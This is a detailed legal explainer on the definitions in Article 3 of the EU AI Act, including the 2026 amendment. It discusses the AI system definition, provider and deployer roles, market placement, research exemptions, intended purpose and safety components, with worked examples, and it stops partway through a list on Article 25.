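# The definitions in Article 3 of the EU AI Act

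## What Article 3 does, and what counts as an AI system

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, requires openness about some AI-generated content, and places separate duties on the companies behind large general-purpose models. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 ("the 2026 amendment"), changed the Act in July 2026. Article 3 lists the Act's definitions.

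Article 3 defines terms such as "provider" and "deployer", which other articles of the Act use to impose duties. It imposes no duties itself. To find out whether a duty applies to a company, a lawyer checks whether the company, its software and its conduct fit the definitions in Article 3.

Article 4, for example, obliges providers and deployers of AI systems to support their staff's AI literacy, which point 56 of Article 3 defines, roughly, as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. Suppose an accountancy firm drafts client letters with a chatbot. The chatbot is an AI system under point 1 of Article 3, and the firm is a deployer under point 4 because it uses the system under its own authority and for its business. Article 4 therefore applies to the firm. It does not apply to an accountant who plans a holiday with the same chatbot at home, since point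 4 excludes personal, non-professional use. A firm that works only with an ordinary spreadsheet is also outside Article 4, because it has no AI system.

Article 3 does not define some important terms. Article 6 sets out which AI systems are "high-risk", and no article defines "AI model", although several definitions depend on it. A system can also meet the definition in point 1 and still fall outside the Act, because Article 2 exempts, among other things, systems exclusively for military use and systems built solely for scientific research.

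### Seventy definitions, many of them borrowed

The original Article had 68 points, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page still shows. The 2026 amendment rewrote point 14 (safety component) and inserted points 14a and 14b. It touched nothing after point 65: the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, still ends at point 68. The total is therefore 70. The Act prints them in one run without headings, but they sort roughly like this:

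| Group | Points | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 3–8, 14a, 14b, 68 | provider, deployer, importer, SME |
| Market events | 9–11, 16, 17 | placing on the market, putting into service, recall |
| Purpose and change | 12–15, 18, 23 | intended purpose, safety component, substantial modification |
| Conformity terms | 20–22, 24, 25, 27, 28 | conformity assessment, CE marking |
| Data | 29–33, 37, 38, 50–52 | training data, personal data, profiling |
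| Biometrics | 34–36, 39–44 | emotion recognition system, publicly accessible space |
| Authorities | 19, 26, 45–48 | market surveillance authority, AI Office |
| Testing | 53–55, 57–59 | regulatory sandbox, informed consent |
| General-purpose models | 63–67 | general-purpose AI model, systemic risk |
| Others | 1, 2, 49, 56, 60–62 | AI system, serious incident, deep fake |

Much of this vocabulary is older than the Act. "Importer", "distributor", "placing on the market", "conformity assessment" and "CE marking" come from EU product-safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and lifts, and have been applied for decades. Article 3 takes its definitions of "personal data" and "profiling" from the General Data Protection Regulation, and its definition of "critical infrastructure" from a 2022 directive. The legislators wrote "deployer", "general-purpose AI model", "systemic risk" and "deep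 fake" for this Act, so there is little earlier case law on those terms.

The two definitions added in 2026 also come from Commission recommendations on company size. Point 14a covers micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Point 14b covers small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs), which exceed those limits but have fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, the European Parliament and Council say they added the SMC category because companies that outgrow the SME category face much the same administrative burden as before and should not immediately be subject to the rules for large firms.

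A company with the new SMC label may file simplified technical documentation. For most infringements, its maximum fine is now the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while a large company faces the higher. For breach of a provider's main duties, those figures are €15 million and 3%, so an SMC with a turnover of €120 million risks a fine of €3.6 million instead of €15 million. The lower maximum does not apply to fines for prohibited practices.

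### The AI system definition, element by element

Point 1 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to work with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and, in pursuit of stated or unstated objectives, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split this definition into seven elements and add that a system need not show all seven during both development and use.

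Six of the seven elements exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers anything that computes, including quantum computers and biological systems with computing capacity. On autonomy, the Commission rules out only systems that work entirely by manual control; a program that takes typed input and produces a result nobody exactly specified is independent enough. Adaptiveness, meaning that a system goes on learning in use, is optional because the definition uses the word "may". The objectives can be explicit, such as a cost function that the developer wrote into the code, or implicit in the training data. They are distinct from the intended purpose. An office assistant's objective might be to answer questions accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks. The outputs are predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and nearly all useful software produces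 at least one of these. Even a change in a database counts as influence on a virtual environment.

That leaves "infers" to separate AI from other systems. In the everyday sense, a system infers when it derives an output from an input, as a pocket calculator does. The Commission reads "infers how to" more broadly, to also cover the building phase, in which developers use a technique by which the system derives a method for getting from input to output. Recital 12 of the Act names two families of such techniques. Machine learning derives the method from data, as when a spam filter learns from e-mails that people have labelled. Logic- and knowledge-based approaches draw conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded, as early medical diagnosis programs did. The recital excludes software that only executes rules "defined solely by natural persons".

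An expert system is hard to distinguish from ordinary software because both run on rules that people wrote. The expert system differs in that it combines the rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote down in advance, but this is a difference of degree.

### What the Commission leaves out, and why the exclusions are disputed

The Commission approved a draft of the guidelines on 6 February 2025 and adopted the final version on 29 July. In it, the Commission describes four kinds of software that may fall outside the definition even though some of them infer "in a narrow manner":

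- Systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation. The examples include machine learning that accelerates a physics-based weather model and a program that allocates satellite bandwidth.
- Basic data processing, such as database queries, standard spreadsheets and sales dashboards.
- Classical heuristics, meaning rule-of-thumb methods for finding good-enough solutions. The example is a traditional chess program.
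- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

Some of the European Commission's reasons for excluding systems have no basis in Article 3, though few people would object to excluding spreadsheets. The Commission accepts that simple predictors may technically use machine learning but excludes them "due to its performance", although point 1 sets no performance threshold. It also treats long-established use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing, but point 1 has no age limit either. Another reason it gives for exclusion is a limited capacity to adjust output autonomously, which looks much like a lack of adaptiveness, the one element that the text makes optional.

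This could matter most for logistic regression, a statistical formula that turns factors such as income and past defaults into a probability. A computer fits the weight of each factor to past cases with known outcomes, which matches the Commission's description of supervised learning. But the guidelines' paragraph on optimisation mentions linear and logistic regression in a sentence that could exclude from the definition either regression models themselves or only tools that speed up regression. Banks have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, and the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If the models themselves are excluded, a bank could avoid the high-risk rules by choosing an older method for the same decision.

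The law firm Linklaters complained in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"* that the guidelines create more uncertainty than they resolve. But it doubted that this matters much, because the heavily regulated uses will often involve technology sophisticated enough to count as AI under any interpretation. That seems right for face recognition or a chatbot that screens job applicants. It is less convincing for credit scoring, which is also regulated but often relies on simple models.

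The Act's heavy duties apply to a few uses of AI. The European Commission similarly says that the vast majority of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the Act. This is slightly overstated, because the literacy duty in Article 4 covers providers and deployers of AI systems of every kind.

### A borderline program

The chess program is a good test because the Commission has said whether it counts as an AI system. Such a program uses the minimax method. It lists its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores each final position with a formula that a programmer wrote, say nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score.

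The program runs on a machine, chooses moves without help, has an explicit objective, and outputs decisions that change a virtual board. The Commission says it does not infer, because it evaluates positions without learning from data. But learning from data is only one of the two routes to inference in recital 12. The other is logic- and knowledge-based techniques, among which the guidelines list "search and optimisation methods", and minimax is a textbook search method. The 2026 amendment makes the exclusion even harder to defend. Its new Annex XIV, a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, has an entry for "AI systems based on search and optimisation", so the legislators evidently thought that such systems exist.

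Going by the text of the definition, the chess program looks closer to being an AI system than not, and the Commission seems to have excluded it for a practical reason, to keep old and harmless software out. Few people would object in the case of chess, but a city could use a closely related method to assign children to schools, with a program that searches through possible allocations and scores each one by a hand-written formula. The Act lists assigning people to educational institutions among its high-risk uses. If the chess exclusion applies to the method, the city's program is outside the Act. The exclusion could instead apply only to trivial uses, but the definition gives no basis for that because it doesn't mention use.

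The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 would have settled both cases. It defined an AI system as software that was developed with one or more techniques listed in an annex and that generates outputs for objectives set by humans. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a third group made up of statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation. This list covered both regression and minimax. Critics found the definition far too broad because it included a great deal of ordinary statistics. The legislators dropped the annex and adopted wording close to that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition many governments share. They changed "software" to "machine-based system", removed the requirement that humans set the objectives, added autonomy and adaptiveness, and replaced the list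 of techniques with the word "infers". The new text will stay current for longer, but developers can no longer tell whether a system is covered by looking up its technique.

### General-purpose AI models

A model is the trained component, the file of numbers that turns an input into an output. A system is what people use, which combines the model with an interface and whatever else makes it work as a product. The Act regulates the two separately. Point 63 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems, regardless of how its provider markets it. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not yet reached the market.

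If a laboratory offers such a model and a software company builds a contract-drafting assistant on it, the laboratory must meet the duties that Chapter V of the Act sets for model providers. The company is a "downstream provider" under point 68 and is responsible for the assistant as an AI system. If the assistant can serve many purposes, it is also a "general-purpose AI system" under point 66. One company can be both model provider and downstream provider, as when a laboratory sells a chatbot that runs on its own model.

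Developers cannot directly measure "significant generality", so in July 2025 the Commission supplied an indicative criterion in separate guidelines on the obligations of general-purpose model providers. A model meets it if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) and it can generate language, as text or audio, or generate images or video from text. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. By that estimate, a model with one billion parameters exceeds the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The threshold is one hundredth of the 10²⁵ operations above which Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and belongs in the more strictly regulated class of models with systemic risk.

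The definition itself can override either half of the criterion. A model that only transcribes speech may pass the compute threshold and produce text, but still be too narrow to meet the definition. A model below the threshold may qualify if it is unusually general.

### What the guidelines are worth, and what the Court has decided

These guidelines are not binding. The European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a company that relied on an exclusion could still lose in court. The guidelines still have practical force because Member States must take them into account in their rules on penalties, and because the Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models, so its reading of point 63 guides enforcement.

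Two cases from the Sofia District Court have brought the Act before the Court of Justice. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, believed they were the first in any EU court to invoke its substantive provisions. In Case C-806/24, described in Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer objected to the automatic calculation of the fees. The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), lists 17 questions, mostly on consumer law and on Article 86, the right to an explanation of certain AI-assisted decisions. None concerns the definition of an AI system, which is unfortunate because a billing program that only multiplies usage by tariff follows human-written rules and probably falls outside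 Article 86.

Case C-245/25, a dispute between two insurers, comes closer. The Sofia court asks whether "high-risk AI system" includes software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" and helps an expert witness write a report. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), the program simulates a road accident from data that the expert enters. If it only applies equations of motion written by its programmers, it is ordinary software under recital 12. The question does not distinguish automation from AI, and the Court could hardly answer it fully without doing so. Neither case had produced a ruling on an Article 3 term when Smith wrote in May 2026, and EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* still listed the insurers' case as pending in August.

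### When the duties apply

The definitions have applied since February 2025, but many of the duties that rely on them start later. After the 2026 amendment, the main dates are:

- 2 February 2025: the definitions, AI literacy and the original list of prohibited practices.
- 2 August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose AI models.
- 2 August 2026: most of the rest, including the transparency duties in Article 50.
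- 2 December 2026: the new bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Generative systems on the market before August 2026 must also mark their output as artificial from this date.
- 2 December 2027: high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028: high-risk systems under the product-safety laws in Annex I.

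High-risk systems already on the market when the new requirements start to apply to them are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

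## Who is a provider, who is a deployer, and when duties begin

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A company can hold different roles for different AI systems, so a bank can be the provider of a fraud detector it built and the deployer of a chatbot it rents.

### The provider

Point 3 of Article 3 defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and who places the system or model on the market, or puts the system into service, under their own name or trademark. A company that gives its system away for free can also be a provider.

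The condition about the name determines which firm is responsible when one writes the software and another launches it. If a supermarket chain orders a shopping assistant from a software house and releases it under the chain's own brand, the chain is the provider, even though it wrote no code. Fabiano (2025) argues in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* that this condition stops companies from escaping the provider's duties by outsourcing the technical work while keeping commercial control.

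In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) applies the definition in the same way. If a developer uploads a model to an online repository, the provider is the developer, not the company hosting the repository. When a consortium commissions a model, its coordinator is usually the provider, though the consortium itself may be.

The provider of a high-risk system has the longest list of duties. It must build the system to meet the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment before release. Afterwards it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. Article 50 adds transparency duties for some systems, whether or not they are high-risk. Providers must ensure that people are informed when they are talking to a machine, and must put a machine-readable mark on generated content.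 Providers of general-purpose models must document them and adopt a copyright policy, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk.

### The deployer

A deployer only uses the system, under its own authority and not for personal, non-professional purposes, so its duties are lighter than a provider's. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls and report problems. Article 50 requires deployers to tell people when an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating on them, and to label deep fakes.

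The Commission's 2021 proposal defined the deployer in almost the same way but used the term "user". The recitals do not explain why the legislators changed the word. They probably did so because "user" ordinarily means anyone who operates a program, including a customer who types a question into a bank's chatbot, whereas the definition is meant to cover the bank. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which interpret Article 50, use the phrase "deployers or other users", so "user" can still refer to the customer.

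In the same guidelines, the Commission treats freelance work and any activity that regularly earns a person money as professional. A student who uses a chatbot to write homework is not a deployer, and neither is a private individual who makes deep fakes and spreads them on social media. The guidelines set no limit on the size of the audience for those deep fakes.

A court may not accept that last example. Data-protection law has a similar exemption for personal activities, and in *Lindqvist* (2003) the Court of Justice refused to apply it to a woman who had published details about her colleagues on an open website. Article 2(10) of the AI Act repeats the Act's exception for personal activities and requires the activity to be "purely" personal, so the Court could read that exception just as strictly.

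### What "authority" means

In July 2026, the European Commission approved its Article 50 guidelines, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). According to the Commission, a company has authority over a system if it takes responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used, including its outputs, even if the company has no technical control over the system. A newspaper whose editors use a text generator on the vendor's servers is therefore a deployer, because the newspaper decides what the generator is for.

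The editors are not separate deployers, since they act under the newspaper's instructions. If freelancers operate the system on the newspaper's behalf and under its control, the newspaper remains the deployer. Online platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's AI-generated content aren't deployers either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve any labels. A company that builds an image generator and uses it to make deep fakes is both provider and deployer, so it must ensure that the output carries the machine-readable mark and add a label that people can see.

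The deployer is harder to identify when a client hires an advertising agency. A client that merely orders an advertisement, without deciding or controlling whether and how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. But if the client insists on an AI-generated spokeswoman and approves every scene, it has helped to decide whether and how to use AI, which is close to the Commission's test for authority. Nothing in point 4 limits a system to one deployer, so client and agency could both be responsible for the label, and they would do well to agree in their contract who adds it.

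### Companies outside the Union

A provider that places a system on the Union market falls under the Act wherever the provider is based. Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign providers and deployers whose system stays abroad, if its output is used in the Union. However, according to the European Commission, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use of the output in Europe does not by itself trigger the duties of providers of interactive and generative systems.

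For deployers, the test is whether they foresee that the output will spread to the Union and direct or authorise this. Posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet is enough. Read literally, this means that a design studio in Chile must follow EU labelling rules for an AI-made video of a local politician on its public website, even if all its customers are Chilean. The guidelines excuse deployers whose content reaches the Union through channels they could neither foresee nor control, but the studio can hardly claim this about its own website.

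### The other roles in the supply chain

An importer is a person or company in the Union that places on the market a system bearing the name or trademark of someone outside the Union. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes a system available on the Union market. Both mainly check the work of others. For a high-risk system, the importer verifies that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment and drawn up the documentation, and the distributor checks the CE marking and accompanying papers.

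An authorised representative is based in the Union and has accepted a written mandate to carry out a provider's obligations on its behalf. Providers outside the Union must appoint one for high-risk systems and for most general-purpose models. The definitions of importer and distributor cover only systems, so for a foreign model the representative may be the only party European authorities can easily reach.

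A downstream provider, which builds a model into its own system, can claim information from the model's provider. It can also take on that provider's duties. If a developer first supplies a model outside the Union and its customer then sells a system containing the model in the Union, the European Commission considers the model to have reached the Union market too. The developer is normally the model's provider, but if it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the Union, the customer becomes the provider of the model as well as the system.

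"Operator" is the collective term for most of these actors. Point 8 also includes the product manufacturer, which Article 3 does not define. Product-safety laws do, and the European Commission's guidance on the EU's General Product Safety Regulation lists the manufacturer among the "economic operators". The term "product manufacturer" matters for AI inside regulated products. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page treats a lift maker as the provider of a high-risk AI safety component in its lifts if it sells the two together under its own name.

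### Three market events

Points 9 to 11 define the events that start most duties. Making a system or model available on the market means supplying it commercially, for payment or free of charge, so that others can distribute or use it in the Union. Placing it on the market means doing this for the first time, and later sales only make it available. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use directly to a deployer, or for its own use in the Union, for the system's intended purpose.

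The Commission explains these terms from product-safety law in a notice called the Blue Guide, which ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022) describes as not legally binding but key to interpreting the rules. The terms fit software fairly well because supply need not involve a physical object. Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) gives the example of a biometric identification system from outside the EU. Its provider places it on the market by offering it in a single Member State, even if customers can only access it online.

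The Act matches the Blue Guide less closely on putting into service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, points out that under the Blue Guide this happens when the end user first uses the product. The Act refers instead to supply for first use. If a hospital receives a diagnostic system in May and first uses it in September, the provider put it into service in May under the Act's wording, but most of the hospital's duties as a deployer begin only in September.

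### Models used only inside a company

Point 11 defines "putting into service" only for AI systems, so a company can place a general-purpose model on the market but cannot put it into service. That makes some sense, since people use models through systems, but it leaves a possible gap. The Act's duties for model providers start when they place a model on the market, and a developer that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own staff has not obviously supplied anything on the market. Developers do use new models internally first. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, according to company documentation that Pistillo cites.

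Recital 97 closes much of the gap. If a developer builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. A company that sorts its archive with its own model would qualify, but an insurer whose model recommends which claims to reject would not. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) notes that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. An AI laboratory whose staff in Paris write code with an unreleased model with systemic risk would therefore have to meet the model duties.

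All this rests on a recital, which can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Point 10 still requires supply "on the Union market", and a laboratory could argue that giving a tool to its own employees does not meet that requirement. Pistillo considers reading "placing on the market" to include use in the provider's own business, but concedes that this would remove most of the difference between that term and "putting into service". Pistillo prefers the argument from the recital, partly because the Act would otherwise have the odd result of covering internal systems built on narrow models while exempting the more capable ones built on general-purpose models. That argument seems persuasive.

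One duty on model providers starts before the model is placed on the market. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. At that point the developer has not placed the model on the market, so under the literal wording of point 3 it is not yet the model's provider. The duty can apply this early only if "provider" includes a developer that plans to release the model.

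### An example: a credit-scoring system from Toronto

Suppose that Northlake, a company in Toronto, develops LoanLens, software that uses machine learning to score loan applicants. In 2028, when the high-risk requirements already apply to credit scoring, a Rotterdam company imports LoanLens and supplies it to a reseller in Warsaw, which sells it to a bank in Kraków. Everyone leaves Northlake's name on the software.

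| Who | Role | When duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Northlake | Provider | Must finish the conformity assessment before LoanLens reaches the market, then monitor it |
| Compliance firm in Dublin | Authorised representative | On accepting Northlake's written mandate, which must precede the first supply |
| Rotterdam company | Importer | Must check Northlake's compliance before its first supply to the reseller, which places LoanLens on the market |
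| Warsaw reseller | Distributor | Must check the marking and papers before making LoanLens available to the bank |
| Kraków bank | Deployer | Must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, then follow the instructions and oversee the system |

The definitions of provider and importer are slightly untidy because both use "place on the market", which means first supply, and there can be only one first supply. The sensible reading is that the Rotterdam company's supply counts for both, since the Act requires importers to check on a provider, which is possible only if both exist.

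The bank's loan officers are not deployers, because they work under its authority. The applicants are people affected by the system. If the bank bought online access directly from Northlake in Toronto, there would be no importer or distributor, and Northlake would place LoanLens on the market itself. If the reseller sold LoanLens as "WarsawScore", the reseller would become the provider. If the bank had built the software for itself, it would be both provider and deployer, and its provider duties would be tied to the moment it put the system into service for its own use.

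If LoanLens also contained a general-purpose language model that read applicants' bank statements, Northlake would be a downstream provider. If the model's developer had ruled out its use in the Union, Northlake would also have the duties of a provider of general-purpose models.

### Research and trials before release

Article 2(6), one of the Act's two exemptions for research, covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The European Commission gives the example of researchers who build a talking AI system to test whether people can tell it from a human. The researchers don't have to tell participants that it is a machine, but the exemption ends if anyone also uses the system for something else.

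Commercial laboratories can rely on this exemption less than the word "research" suggests, because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. Pistillo would exempt a model that a laboratory deliberately trains to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, but not a system that helps develop the next commercial model. The line is hard to draw when basic research later improves a product. Pistillo borrows two tests from EU chemicals law, the scale of the research and its purpose, but doubts the scale test because scientific projects such as CERN's particle collider can be enormous.

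Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Training runs and laboratory tests clearly qualify, but developers also test unfinished models on outsiders. Schnurr describes public comparison platforms such as LMArena, where visitors' feedback helps to rank competing models, and A/B tests, in which a provider sends some users of an existing service to the new version and compares the results. Developers also offer private previews to selected business customers.

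The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". Article 60 allows providers of high-risk systems to run such tests under a plan, with registration, supervision and the participants' informed consent. Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models or for systems that are not high-risk. If the exemption does not apply to such a model or system, its developer may have to meet all the usual duties as soon as the first outside tester uses it.

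Supporters of a wide exemption can point to the definition of real-world testing in point 57. It refers to systems, not models, and describes tests meant, among other things, to verify conformity with the Act. An experiment in which visitors choose which of two answers they prefer doesn't have that aim, so it arguably isn't real-world testing. Supporters can also argue on practical grounds that real users expose faults that fixed benchmarks miss, and that a developer that must comply in full before every trial may run fewer trials.

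But even if point 57 does not apply, the exemption ends once the model is placed on the market, and supplying it for free can count as placing it there. The European Commission lists access through a programming interface and a chatbot on a website among the ways of placing a model on the market, and makes no exception for trial versions. A broad exemption would also be easy to abuse, since a company could call its product a "preview" for years.

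The narrow reading seems stronger for comparison platforms and private previews. A platform open to visitors in the Union looks much like the chatbot on the Commission's list, and preview customers use the model for their own business. The developer can less easily deny a commercial activity because, as Pistillo reports, the Blue Guide requires only a "business related context".

Whether an A/B test creates new duties depends more on what has changed. If the provider has only trained its existing model a little further, it already has duties for that model, and the test may add few. A new model is harder to exempt, because its first users in the Union receive real answers through a commercial service. In a high-risk system, even a modest update could count as a substantial modification. The exemption is safest when a small panel of recruited testers works through set tasks on the developer's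 own equipment, since the developer doesn't give them anything to use for themselves.

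## Intended purpose, safety components and substantial modification

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, rather than technologies, so whether a system falls under it depends on the use the provider intends. The same text-analysis software can be high-risk when one company sells it for recruitment but not when another sells it for sorting customer complaints.

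### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Point 12 of Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation establish this use. A provider can't rely only on the most convenient of these documents. If the manual describes a program for sorting letters and the sales brochure recommends it for sorting job applications, both uses are part of its intended purpose.

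The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) make the provider responsible for this assessment. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft, a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification, because the system's intended purpose stays the same.

Point 13 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Such misuse does not make a system high-risk, but the provider of a high-risk system must take it into account when managing risks. For example, a company that sells software for grading short factual answers should expect some teachers to use it on essays, and must assess the risks of that use.

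### Systems sold for almost any task

A general chatbot can rank applicants, grade exams and assess borrowers, even if its provider did not intend those uses. According to the European Commission, if the provider presents such a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies especially where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough to avoid the high-risk classification if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use. The exclusions must be clear, concrete and the same in all materials.

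The case for this reading is that a provider could otherwise advertise an assistant for "everything your HR department does" and disclaim recruitment in a clause few customers read. Customers would then be responsible for a conformity assessment they could hardly carry out, since the provider knows far more about how it trained and tested the system. Point 12 also lists promotional materials, so a disclaimer should not automatically override an advertisement.

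The objection is that the draft turns foreseeable use into intended use. It says that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, but two paragraphs later it gives foreseeability as a reason to treat a use as intended. Medical-device law, which also relies on the manufacturer's purpose, gives the objection some support. In *Brain Products* (2012), a case about equipment for recording brain activity, the Court of Justice held that a manufacturer need not certify a product as a medical device if it did not design the product for medical use.

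The objection would defeat a rule based on capability alone, but the draft's rule applies only if the provider also presents the system as broadly applicable. A company that sells an assistant for any office task can hardly call ranking job applicants misuse. The draft's position is weaker when the provider's materials are general and never mention recruitment, because point 12 refers to the use "as specified" in those materials.

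The law firm DLA Piper (2026), by contrast, argues that because the user decides what to do with a tool such as ChatGPT, the user defines its intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties. That is hard to reconcile with point 12, which names only the provider. The user can still take on those duties by changing the intended purpose under Article 25.

In practice, the draft would probably do more to improve exclusions than to bring about conformity assessments of chatbots, because consistently excluding the Annex III uses is much cheaper than meeting the high-risk requirements for all of them.

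The guidelines apparently remained a draft in early December 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded both reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) did not list the final version among the developments of late November.

### Safety components

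A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the product-safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment.

Under the original point 14, a component was a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangered the health and safety of persons or property. The Act did not explain what a safety function was. The European Parliament and Council thought this could make too many systems high-risk, so the 2026 amendment kept the old wording and added that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property.

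The amendment also added three paragraphs to Article 6, and the first two concern safety components. Under paragraph 1a, systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as convenience, automation or performance optimisation are not safety components. Under paragraph 1b, such a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

One example in the European Commission's draft is a lift in which AI decides when the doors close. The provider built the feature to shorten waiting times, so it has no safety function. But if the software misjudges an obstacle, the doors could injure a passenger. This risk makes the feature a safety component under both the old wording and the new, even if the manufacturer describes it as a convenience.

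The draft makes the same distinction for home heating. Software that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion, while software that only learns when the household wants heat is not, as long as the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill. The danger must be more than theoretical, so the manufacturer has to examine how the product behaves when the AI fails.

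The new paragraphs in Article 6 leave it unclear whether a component is a safety component if its failure endangers only property. Point 14 still covers such failures, but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. For example, a convenience feature that could flood a kitchen without hurting anyone seems to be a safety component under point 14 but not under paragraph 1a. The more specific rule in Article 6 probably prevails, but the legislators did not state this.

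Manufacturers cannot simply reuse the classification from their own sector's law. Schnurr points out that the EU's Machinery Regulation excludes parts that a machine needs to function from its definition of a safety component, but the AI Act does not. The same control software can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

The condition about third-party assessment may matter even more. Many companies assumed that it excluded products whose manufacturers check conformity themselves. As Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) explains, the Commission disagrees where the law allows self-assessment only if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards, the official technical standards for that law. The firm considers this broader than a plain reading of the Act. It has a point,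 since Article 6 uses the word "third-party", and a manufacturer that follows a standard is still checking its own product. Under Article 6(1c), added by the 2026 amendment, a third-party assessment does not count if the law requires it solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

### Substantial modification

A conformity assessment covers a system as it was on a particular day, but providers and customers keep changing software. Point 23 determines when a change is large enough to require a new assessment. A change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

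- It happens after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Read literally, "affects" could include improvements. An update that makes a system more accurate for everyone, for example, changes its compliance with the accuracy requirement. The Commission's Blue Guide uses a more sensible test, which is whether the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. It also says that manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not alter, so a new assessment can be much shorter than the first.

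Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Suppose a credit-scoring system updates itself monthly from new repayment data, and its provider has documented these updates and a requirement that the error rate for every age group stay below 8%. The exception covers a rise in one group's error rate from 6% to 7%, but not a rise to 10%, because the provider never showed that the system would be acceptable at that level.

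### When another company becomes the provider

Article 25(1) lists three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
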